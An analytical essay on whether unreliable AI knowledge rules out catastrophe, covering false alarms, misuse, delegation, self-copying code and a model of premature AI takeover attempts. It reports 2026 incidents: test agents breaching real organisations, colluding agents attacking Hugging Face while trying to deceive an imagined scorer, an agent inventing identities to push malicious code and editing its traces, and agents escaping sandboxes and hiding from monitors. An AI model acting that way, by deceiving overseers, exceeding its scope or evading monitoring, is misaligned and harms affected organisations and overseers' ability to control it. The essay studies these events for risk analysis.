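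Success is also evidence only about the environment where the agent achieved it. Astra's near-perfect games show that it can work out consistent rules from a few dozen moves. We can infer little from this about what it would learn from a few dozen conversations with a suspicious official, who may lie or behave differently the next day.

Embarrassing errors can also have causes other than a lack of understanding. Before Astra's release, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it credits with solving open problems in mathematics, did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. When OpenAI used its own harness, which preserved Sol's earlier reasoning and compressed its history, Sol completed all six levels. An observer who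 saw only the official result would have concluded that Sol could not understand the game.

An agent sometimes performs badly because of what its training encouraged it to do, even when it has the relevant knowledge. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its bad deals because it was trained to be helpful and so behaved like a friend who wants to be nice. Later models in the same family negotiate harder, and Opus 5.5 refused customers' refund requests in Vending-Bench. Safety filters can also hide knowledge. SemiAnalysis notes that they lowered some models' GDPx scores in cybersecurity and biology, where the models may have known more than the filters let them use.

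One way to separate these causes is to change something other than the agent's knowledge, such as its memory, instructions or filters, and see whether the error disappears. By that standard, Sol's failure was not caused by ignorance. Claudius's unrealistic prices were only partly caused by ignorance, because it didn't know the right prices but could find them once a procedure made it look. The onion contract may be a similar case, since accounts of the 1958 law are easy to find and neither agent checked.

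Errors that persist after such changes are better evidence for the sceptic. The finance tasks in GDPx may provide such evidence, because nearly every company's model failed them. But the score is the share of attempts that pass, so an agent could find most of the facts in 2,000 files and still get zero. To find out what it had missed, someone would have to give it the missing facts one at a time until it succeeded.

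## Routes to catastrophe that need no well-informed AI planner

Epidemics and famines have killed millions of people without anyone planning them. An AI might contribute to such a disaster by acting on a mistaken belief, by helping a person who has a plan, by taking over decisions that people used to make, or by setting off something that copies itself. All of these take knowledge, but the AI may need very little of it. Premise 1 excludes these routes, because it holds that an AI could cause a catastrophe only by carrying out capable plans. Many of the agents that ran shops and start-ups planned badly, but their losses are less reassuring if these routes are possible.

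### Acting on a mistaken belief

On 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellite system had in fact misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

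The computers had no plan and no understanding of war. Engineers had put the knowledge needed to kill millions of people into the missiles years earlier, and officers had written the launch procedures. Petrov caught the error in 1983, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had passed the warning on as genuine. A mistake like this can become a catastrophe only if someone has already built the means, the machine's output can set them off (directly or through a person who trusts it), and nobody catches the error in time.

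Soldiers do not always catch such errors. In March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile built to attack air defences, and the soldiers fired on its recommendation. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the system for recognising friendly aircraft failed.

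The US Army had expected heavy missile attacks, so it let the batteries work largely on their own. In the first 30 days of fighting there were nine ballistic missile attacks that they might have countered, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. An invented error rate shows why the wrong expectation matters. Suppose a computer recognises every missile but also mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile:

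| | Real missiles | Aircraft sorties | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy attack | 9,000 | 41,000 | 41 | 0.5% |
| What happened in Iraq | 9 | 41,000 | 41 | 82% |

The computer is equally accurate in both rows, but a soldier who believed every alarm would almost always be right under heavy attack and usually be wrong in Iraq.

A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. According to a study that Brookings cites, the operator approved the computer's recommendation without independently checking the information. The army later required crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode. But crews still usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The computer had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, so the new rule might not save a jet if the computer made the same error again.

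In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, the engineer Cummings calls for a ban on using systems such as LLMs to control or guide weapons until developers can predict when those systems will hallucinate. She distinguishes four levels of reasoning. A drone needs skills to stay level, rules to keep within its area, knowledge to plan when no rule fits, and expertise to judge a situation full of unknowns. She thinks existing automation is good at skills and rules, but that war also demands knowledge and expertise.

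Her example of a decision that takes expertise is the 1991 US bombing of an Iraqi plant whose sign said, in English, that it made baby milk. American officials called the sign a ruse to hide a biological weapons factory, and people still dispute that claim. To decide well, someone would have to know what the plant had produced, whether the Iraqis could have converted it, and whether they would put up a false sign. A system that sometimes invents facts makes such a decision harder. Cummings doubts that human supervisors would solve the problem, because people who receive a lot of false information under time pressure tend to start approving whatever the machine recommends.

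Many of her figures come from GPT-4, and later models make fewer errors. But she would keep the ban until developers can predict the errors, which a lower error rate does not guarantee. She acknowledges the objection that such systems cannot mature without exposure to the real world, and proposes testing them on physical ranges.

Cummings accepts much of what sceptics say about the unreliability of AI, but concludes that this unreliability makes AI dangerous. Her conclusion is compatible with the sceptics' because she is considering systems that people have already connected to weapons. Unreliability makes an AI worse at plotting against people, but also worse at operating those weapons.

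Better systems may not reduce the total harm from mistakes if people trust them with more decisions. A system that errs once in ten decisions and makes a hundred decisions a year would make ten errors a year. If its successor errs once in a thousand decisions but people trust it with a million a year, it would make a thousand errors, and fewer people would be checking for them.

Even a superintelligence might make catastrophic mistakes. Practical skill comes largely from trial and error, and there are no past failures to learn from when something is radically new. A superintelligence might therefore kill everyone by accident in a physics experiment that no person understood well enough to stop. A capable enough system could test its ideas in simulations first, though Titotal's bandgap calculations suggest that some simulations would be too slow or too inaccurate for this. The danger may be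 greatest before superintelligence, if the first AGI is a good engineer but a bad strategist.

### Agents that misunderstood their tests

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. Three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model) breached three organisations. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* dates the earliest incident to April. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

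Anthropic told the models in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic wrote that Claude acted under the "false belief" that everything it could reach was part of the exercise (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six led to breaches. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring that normally guard against misuse.

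On this account, the models resemble an actor who fires a real gun after someone tells him it is a prop. Anthropic was more critical in a later assessment. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic attributes this both to a tendency to disregard or misinterpret such evidence and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

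The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that one model recognised this and continued its attack. The research model breached one organisation, then worked out that the target was real and stopped without prompting.

An accurate prompt might have prevented a breach by a model that believed what it was told. More information would be less likely to stop a model that ignores evidence, and would not stop one that knows the target is real and continues anyway. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what it believes. When Mythos 5 wrote that everything was simulated, it may have been stating a belief or making an excuse.

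In the other incident, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking test that required each agent to use one specified weakness in a program. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be completed that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of the 1,200 that did so went on to attack Hugging Face.

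Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' work. These show what the agents took their situation to be:

| What the agents believed | What was the case |
|---|---|
| The task was impossible to complete as instructed | Usually true of the agents that looked for ways to cheat |
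| Hugging Face was outside the task | True |
| A scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating | False |
| Hugging Face's systems might reveal how to fool the scorer | They found nothing useful for this |

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any of the tasks. They could have submitted these answers and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI used no such scorer, but the agents spent days trying to deceive one and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

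They knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A few limited what they did for ethical reasons, and one of these vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. As far as Wijk and colleagues could find, none tried to alert a human.

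They had so much material to read that they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. They found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

If the agents had known how OpenAI would score them, they would presumably have submitted the answers and stopped. They would still have cheated, but they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. In this case ignorance made the agents more harmful, because it gave them a mistaken reason to break in and they had the skill to do it. In other cases ignorance held them back. For example, they could not work out when their machines would restart. One agent made a confident prediction that was wrong, and large waves of restarts later caught the agents off guard.

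A sceptic can reply that none of these mistakes came close to a catastrophe. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and the company locked out the rest the next day. The Patriots killed three airmen, and the army changed its rules. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, reports that there is a consensus among nuclear-armed states, at least for now, that automating a retaliatory launch is too dangerous. As long as that consensus holds, an AI with a mistaken belief cannot launch a nuclear missile by itself.

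This is a good reply about most mistakes, but it depends on what people connect AI to, not on what AI knows. The computers in 1983 could not launch anything either, but they could give a false report to people who could.

### A person with a plan

Suppose a gang planning a bank robbery has a van, a driver, the guards' timetable and someone who used to clean the building, but nobody who can open the safe. An AI with expertise in safes could provide the missing step without knowing anything about the bank. The gang supplies the goal, local knowledge and physical labour that sceptics say an AI lacks.

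How much the AI helps depends on which step it improves. If the gang has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 2% chance of opening the safe, the robbery succeeds about 1.3% of the time. An AI that raises the chance of opening the safe to 40% raises the total to about 26%. If the AI instead made one of the other steps certain, the total would rise only to about 1.5%. Even an assistant that is wrong more often than right can therefore make a large difference if it helps with the step most likely to fail.

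People can also compensate for an AI's errors. An experienced safe-breaker who has forgotten one detail will notice if the AI's suggestion makes no sense, and can try another. A novice may not notice, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from LLMs. The user who could do the most harm is probably someone skilled who is missing one piece of knowledge.

Misuse becomes a catastrophe only if somebody wants mass death or lasting power over everyone else, has nearly everything needed to get it, and gets the rest from AI. Defenders must also fail to stop the attack or contain its effects. Very few people have such aims, but the risk grows with the number of attempts. If a thousand groups each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%.

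Sceptics can point to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and trained scientists. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but fell far short of the cult's hopes, and its attempts to use biological weapons failed. Practical difficulties ruined much of the plan, and an AI that knows only what people have written down might not have solved them. The case is good evidence that intent and money are not enough to cause a catastrophe, but weaker evidence about groups held back by a problem that AI can solve.

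Misuse could also lead to a lasting loss of control without mass death. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems did enough of their work, he would need the cooperation of far fewer people. He would supply the political judgement, so the systems would only need to be competent at their own jobs.

In either case the plan still has to be competent, so misuse leaves part of premise 1 intact. But the planner is a person, so tests of what an AI can plan by itself will not measure the danger. A sceptic may reasonably assign blame by saying that the person, not the AI, causes the catastrophe, but this narrows premise 5 to catastrophes that an AI causes alone.

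### Handing decisions over

Institutions may come to rely on AI systems that usually work well but all fail at once in unusual conditions. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about a thousand points and then recovered most of the loss, largely within half an hour. Automated trading programs had responded to falling prices by selling, which pushed prices down further. An automatic safeguard then halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover once trading resumed.

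Such a program can have an excellent record even if it fails in every crisis, because nearly all of that record comes from ordinary days. The risk is greater when many banks rely on the same supplier. Suppose ten banks each use a program with a 5% chance of misjudging a certain kind of crisis. If the programs fail independently, the chance that all ten misjudge it is about one in ten trillion. If all ten banks use the same model and it makes the same errors at each bank, the chance is 5%.

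Each program needs only enough knowledge to do its own job, and each bank's managers may understand their own program well. But in a crisis, people need to know how all the programs will act together, and it is possible that nobody does.

The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns of similar failures in military AI. A model trained on aerial images of Houston may do badly over Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs, and still produce confident answers. The group says autonomy is most useful to an army when decisions must be fast or communications have failed, which is also when people are least able to correct an error. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. A five-second pause helped steady the futures market, but it is too short for anyone to find out whether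 a plant makes baby milk.

Johnson describes how delegation could make a nuclear crisis worse. AI tools may give commanders a better view of the battlefield and more time to think, but they also speed up the war, which takes that time away. People may defer to the tools because they assume the output is scientific, because the tools are faster than they are, or because they fear the tools will outsmart them. Johnson also gives an opposing argument from the economist Thomas Schelling, that an enemy is less likely to test a threat if retaliation is automatic. Johnson says his own case is mostly deductive, since there is little evidence about how nuclear wars escalate.

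For a shared failure to become a catastrophe, the systems would have to control something like weapons, food or power supplies, and act faster than people could interrupt them. The damage would also have to outlast the crisis. The sceptic can reply that institutions install safeguards after small failures, as stock exchanges have done, and that people can usually switch back to older methods. This reply is strongest where small failures come before a large one and people still know how to use the older methods.

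*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control without a crisis, through a long series of individually reasonable decisions. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and they can pressure it by striking or refusing orders. If AI does the work and the fighting, the government has less reason to listen to them.

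People would still have votes and laws, but losing influence in one area could weaken their influence in another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suited them. No AI would have to seek power or have a plan for society. Thousands of systems that each know one job could together replace the people whose cooperation institutions now need. Scattered knowledge therefore gives no protection here, although Lee, following Hayek, expected it to keep power scattered among people.

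This would require AI to be good and cheap enough to replace people in most of the roles that give them influence. Companies and countries that refused to use it would have to fall behind competitors that did, and people would have to fail to reverse course while they still could.

The sceptic's case about knowledge still applies to gradual disempowerment. If AI never acquires the tacit and local knowledge that many jobs require, employers will continue to need people. An agent that loses money running a shop, for example, will not soon replace shopkeepers. Voters may also tax or regulate AI long before they lose the power to do so. Gradual disempowerment is a counterexample to premise 1, but it still requires AI that is competent at ordinary jobs. Employers will pay to improve that competence, whereas an AI carrying out a secret plan would get only one attempt.

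### Things that copy themselves

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a small program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He had not meant to do damage, but the program infected the same machines repeatedly until many of them became unusable. By a common estimate it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of those online. Morris knew how to make a program spread, but he misjudged how it would behave once it did. The program contained no information about the internet beyond what it needed to copy itself.

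A biological virus has no understanding, yet the 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people. An outbreak's growth depends on how many new copies each copy makes, on average, before it dies out or someone removes it. At an average of 1.1, a thousand copies become about 117,000 after fifty rounds, while at 0.9 about five remain. Natural selection can also improve a virus without any understanding, because the variants that spread best become more common.

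An AI could make the same mistake as Morris if it ran an automated laboratory or maintained software for millions of customers, and misjudged how something it released would spread. It would need the skill to make the thing, but wouldn't have to foresee the result. An AI model could also copy itself, though each copy of a large model needs powerful computers, and whoever pays for them may notice.

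Ideas can spread between agents without anyone copying a model. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent that struggled with the crowded message board set up an inbox for replies, and the practice became common as other agents adopted it. The belief that a scorer was reading transcripts also spread from agent to agent. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined it. Imitation only partly explains this, since some agents planned the work and assigned tasks to others, but most of the agents that joined did not need a plan of their own.

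To become catastrophic, a self-copying process would have to spread faster than people could remove it and either kill directly or disable something people need to survive. A sceptic can reply that worms run out of vulnerable machines, that programmers repair the weaknesses worms exploit, and that epidemics end as people become immune or avoid one another. Even so, the 1918 pandemic caused mass death without a designer. Extinction is much harder to cause, because isolated groups may escape infection and some people may resist it. A pathogen that could overcome all these obstacles would probably need a skilled designer, and therefore knowledge.

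### How much of premise 1 survives

For takeover, premise 1 is nearly true by definition, because deliberately overcoming human resistance would be very hard without a capable plan. An AI could still succeed by luck or by following someone else's plan.

The planner can also be a group of agents. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents on the message board achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. One agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, some of which had time to use it. A sceptic who tests agents one at a time may therefore underestimate what a group knows, although a group can also share a mistake.

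An AI would need fewer steps to take over if people had already given it control of important systems. A prisoner who must get through twenty locked doors, with a 95% chance at each and no retries, escapes about 36% of the time. If the warden has already given him the keys to seventeen of them, his chance rises to about 86%, although he knows no more about the prison. Similarly, an AI that already ran a country's power stations and communications could take control with a much simpler plan than one that had to break into them.

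Premise 1 is false for catastrophe in general. A false alarm can lead to mass death if the weapons are ready and the people in charge believe it, and people could lose control of their future without any system planning it. The premise holds up best for extinction, since a mistake or a self-copying process would probably leave survivors unless someone had designed it not to.

Even if every catastrophe requires competence somewhere, as a sceptic could claim in place of premise 1, that offers little reassurance. The competence can come from people, who have already built nuclear arsenals and can supply an AI with whatever knowledge it lacks. The sceptic can still argue that these routes are unlikely, but would need evidence about safeguards, human intentions and how much power people give to AI. Evidence that AI systems are often wrong would not be enough, because frequent errors make takeover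 less likely but accidents more likely wherever people let those systems act.

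## Whether an AI with flawed beliefs would fail early and give warning

A sceptic who gives up premise 5 can still defend the weaker claim that unreliable knowledge makes a catastrophe less likely. An AI that misjudges its chances might attempt a takeover too soon, fail, and alert everyone. People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a failed or limited AI-caused harm that alerts people to a larger danger.

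Titotal, who doubts that even a superintelligence could calculate every step of a takeover, developed this idea in 2024 as the "Leeroy Jenkins principle". The name comes from a player in a well-known video of the online game World of Warcraft. While his team is planning an attack, Leeroy charges in alone, and the monsters kill him and his unprepared teammates.

Titotal expects some hostile AIs to be like Leeroy, because intelligence does not prevent foolish beliefs. Isaac Newton spent much of his time on alchemy, and Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories did not harm his chess. Similarly, training removes the flaws that make an AI worse at its job, but may leave it with mistaken beliefs about whether it could conquer the planet. One objection is that companies will train AIs in strategy, persuasion, hacking and running large organisations, which are many of the skills a conqueror would need.

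A hostile AI also can't wait until it is certain of winning, because people might discover its plans or replace it, or a stronger AI with different goals might take control first. It may therefore act at the wrong time.

### A thousand plotters

In titotal's simplest model, a thousand hostile AIs prepare in secret, and each attacks when it thinks it has reached a target such as an 80% chance of winning. Reaching the target actually takes 10 years. Each AI makes its own estimate of that time, and the estimates follow a bell curve centred on 10 years with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of the AIs are within two years of the truth. But the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first. When titotal ran the model many times, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years and never close to 10.

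With ten AIs, the first attack most often came at about 7.5 years. With three, it was sometimes on time, because each AI has an even chance of guessing 10 years or more. All three do so in one run out of eight, while all ten do so in about one run out of a thousand.

Titotal also simulated new AIs appearing over five years. As the AIs improve, the preparation time they need falls from 10 years to 1, and their estimates become more accurate. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early.

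The result changed when Titotal spread the releases over 50 years and let the preparation time fall from 100 years to 1. Even the overconfident early AIs then planned to wait so long that a later AI with an accurate estimate attacked before them. Starting from 70 years instead of 100 made the first attack premature again. Whether people get a warning therefore depends on how fast AI improves compared with how long the early plotters plan to wait. Titotal accepts that the argument fails if an AI improves itself from harmless to unbeatable almost at once, though he thinks this is very unlikely. He also warns against taking any of his numbers as predictions.

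### When the plotters make the same mistake

Titotal's thousand AIs make their mistakes independently, but real AIs might share mistakes because a few companies train most of the leading models, using similar methods and much the same text. A thousand agents could even be copies of one model.

To see how much this matters, we can split each AI's error into a part that all the AIs share and a part of its own. If the correlation between any two AIs' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of an AI's own part is 2√(1 − ρ) years. The lowest of a thousand independent draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the centre, so the expected date of the first attack, in years, is

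10 − 3.24 × 2√(1 − ρ)

The author calculated the figures below from titotal's assumptions; they are not titotal's results. They are averages, which are slightly earlier than the most common dates titotal reported.

| Correlation between errors | 1,000 AIs | 10 AIs | 3 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 7.8 years | 8.8 years |
| 0.9 | 8.0 years | 9.0 years | 9.5 years |

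When their errors have a correlation of 0.9, a thousand AIs give about as early a warning as four AIs with independent errors. The date of the first attack also becomes much less predictable, because the shared error can be in either direction. In about one run in seven, the first attack comes after 10 years or more, which practically never happens when the errors are independent.

If the shared error makes all the AIs overconfident, the first attack comes early, but others soon follow. About two-thirds of the thousand AIs attack within a span of 15 months, which leaves people little time to learn from the first failure. Titotal expects one attack to set off others in any case, because the remaining plotters would fear a crackdown.

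Nobody knows the real correlation for judgements like these. The calculation shows only that having many AIs is not enough to guarantee an early warning, because their mistakes must also differ.

### A poor forecaster can be a good attacker

Titotal thinks an AI that forecasts badly will probably attack badly too. But judging an attack's chances of success takes different knowledge from carrying it out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so despite being wrong about how OpenAI would score them.

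His simple model also gives every AI the same ability, but an AI might plan to attack early either because it is overconfident or because it is unusually capable and needs less time. Suppose half of the variance in the estimates reflects real differences in ability, and ability and error are unrelated. By another of the author's own calculations, the first attack would still come at about 3.5 years on average, but the attacker would need about 6.8 years, so it would be three years early instead of six and a half. The model can't be used to calculate its chance of winning at that point. If poor forecasters tend to be less capable, as titotal expects, the first attacker would be less prepared than this.

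Even a failed takeover could kill a great many people. Titotal, who is sceptical that a takeover is imminent, reminds other sceptics that many would-be conquerors failed but still caused much bloodshed. For that reason, he wants regulation and defences against flawed AI.

An early warning also requires the AI to be overconfident, not just ignorant. An AI that knew its estimates were often wrong by two years could wait longer. Developers have already made some models better calibrated on short factual questions. If that improvement extended to strategic judgements, a hostile AI would be less likely to attack too soon. Better calibration could then make AI safer to rely on for ordinary work while making an early warning less likely.

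Titotal answers that an AI might attack even if it correctly put its chances at one in a million, because it expected people to replace it soon or valued victory enough. The attack would almost certainly fail and give people a warning, but its cause would be desperation or ambition rather than a false belief. A sceptic who relies on this answer is therefore arguing about what AIs want rather than what they know.

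### From a failure to a warning

A failed attack helps only if people notice it, work out what happened and act on it. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives reasons to doubt that they would. It argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it.

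For example, a terrorist might use AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the real danger was bad people, and that they needed to hurry to build AI that could stop the next pandemic. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could say that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

The claim that a superintelligence gives no warning is true almost by definition, and it leaves titotal's model mostly intact, because the weaker AIs attack first in his model. The claim about wrong lessons is more serious. The page cites the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers could not rule out that the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance of a leak should have been enough to get the riskiest virus research banned, but most of that research was continuing in August 2025.

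They also give an example of a strong reaction, in which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, and the United States did this because some officials already wanted to. Titotal uses the same attacks to argue that people overreact to frightening new threats, and adds that the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. These cases suggest that a shock can produce a large response, but the response may depend more on politicians' existing plans than on what caused the shock.

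People also have to understand a failure to learn from it. When a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. They redesigned the spacecraft, and later crews reached the Moon. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an AI misbehaves, its developers usually just retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, because they can't trace the problem to a specific fault.

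Other researchers who want a halt to frontier AI development have set further conditions for a useful warning. The event has to come early enough, be sudden and vivid, and surprise people. People have to attribute it to AI and turn against further development, rather than deciding they need more AI for defence. Someone must also have a workable policy ready.

A pandemic could easily fail as a warning because people might be unable to trace it to an AI. Scientists still disagree about where the 1918 influenza began, and it would be harder to prove that an AI had helped design a virus. Cyberattacks show how much vividness matters. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then stopped its pipeline. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians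 for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security field. These researchers conclude that there may never be a warning that leads to an adequate response. Their conclusion rests on judgements about imagined events, but some real events occurred in 2026.

### AISI's runs in July 2026

The AI incidents that companies and testers disclosed that summer provide evidence about whether people notice failures, understand them and respond. They are only a partial test of titotal's argument, because none of them was an attempted takeover.

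AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the institute ran seven models on two simulated networks. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, 19 in all:

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
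| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, so nine out of 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and some later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

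The agent's activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged the agent's use of Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so an agent that avoided Tor might have continued for longer. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

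So far this fits the Leeroy Jenkins principle well. A capable agent acted recklessly and got caught, and its testers tightened their controls on internet access in response. A second tester disclosed similar incidents the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

It is less clear what the incident was a warning of. AISI says the agent was trying to solve its assigned task and that deception emerged as a by-product. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task, but agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls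 such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a genie granting a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Someone who accepts that description may want better instructions and tighter test environments, while someone who sees an early form of scheming may want to stop building stronger models.

Other incidents have taken longer to become public. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports on a list of 59 incidents compiled by Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the disclosures gave the full root cause. The list cannot include incidents that nobody noticed.

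### What companies and governments did

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. That month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

The September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no easy route to the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

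Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. The Hugging Face incident had also prompted OpenAI to begin a review, after which it told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One visible failure can therefore lead a company to look for others.

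These responses show that a leading company will interrupt valuable work over failures that did little damage, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for long. The company repaired particular flaws in eleven days, then went back to training the same kind of system.

The US government relied mainly on promises. In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and outside audits. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to appoint an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. It is not yet known whether they will meet these dates or what the auditors will find.

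The AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in a congressional committee in late November, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. AISI's runs were also tests.

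Another draft, which Anthropic has shared with Congress, would let the government ask a court to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of soon killing or badly hurting more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. Officials could still cite a small failure as evidence of such a risk, but they would have to persuade a judge.

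Public concern is widespread, though only some of it is about loss of control. In an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, which people oppose partly because they use energy and water. A September poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas to make law. We can't tell how much of this concern the summer's incidents caused, because company leaders were publicly calling for a slower pace at the same time.

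Early failures can prevent a later takeover only if defences improve faster than the AIs that might attack them. The repairs at OpenAI and AISI's new controls improve defences, but they don't automatically reach everyone who runs agents. In October, agents in an outside experiment reportedly probed the live website of Epoch AI after researchers gave them an impossible task and told them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand account in Russian, puts the number of agents at about 40. AISI had warned two months earlier that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules.
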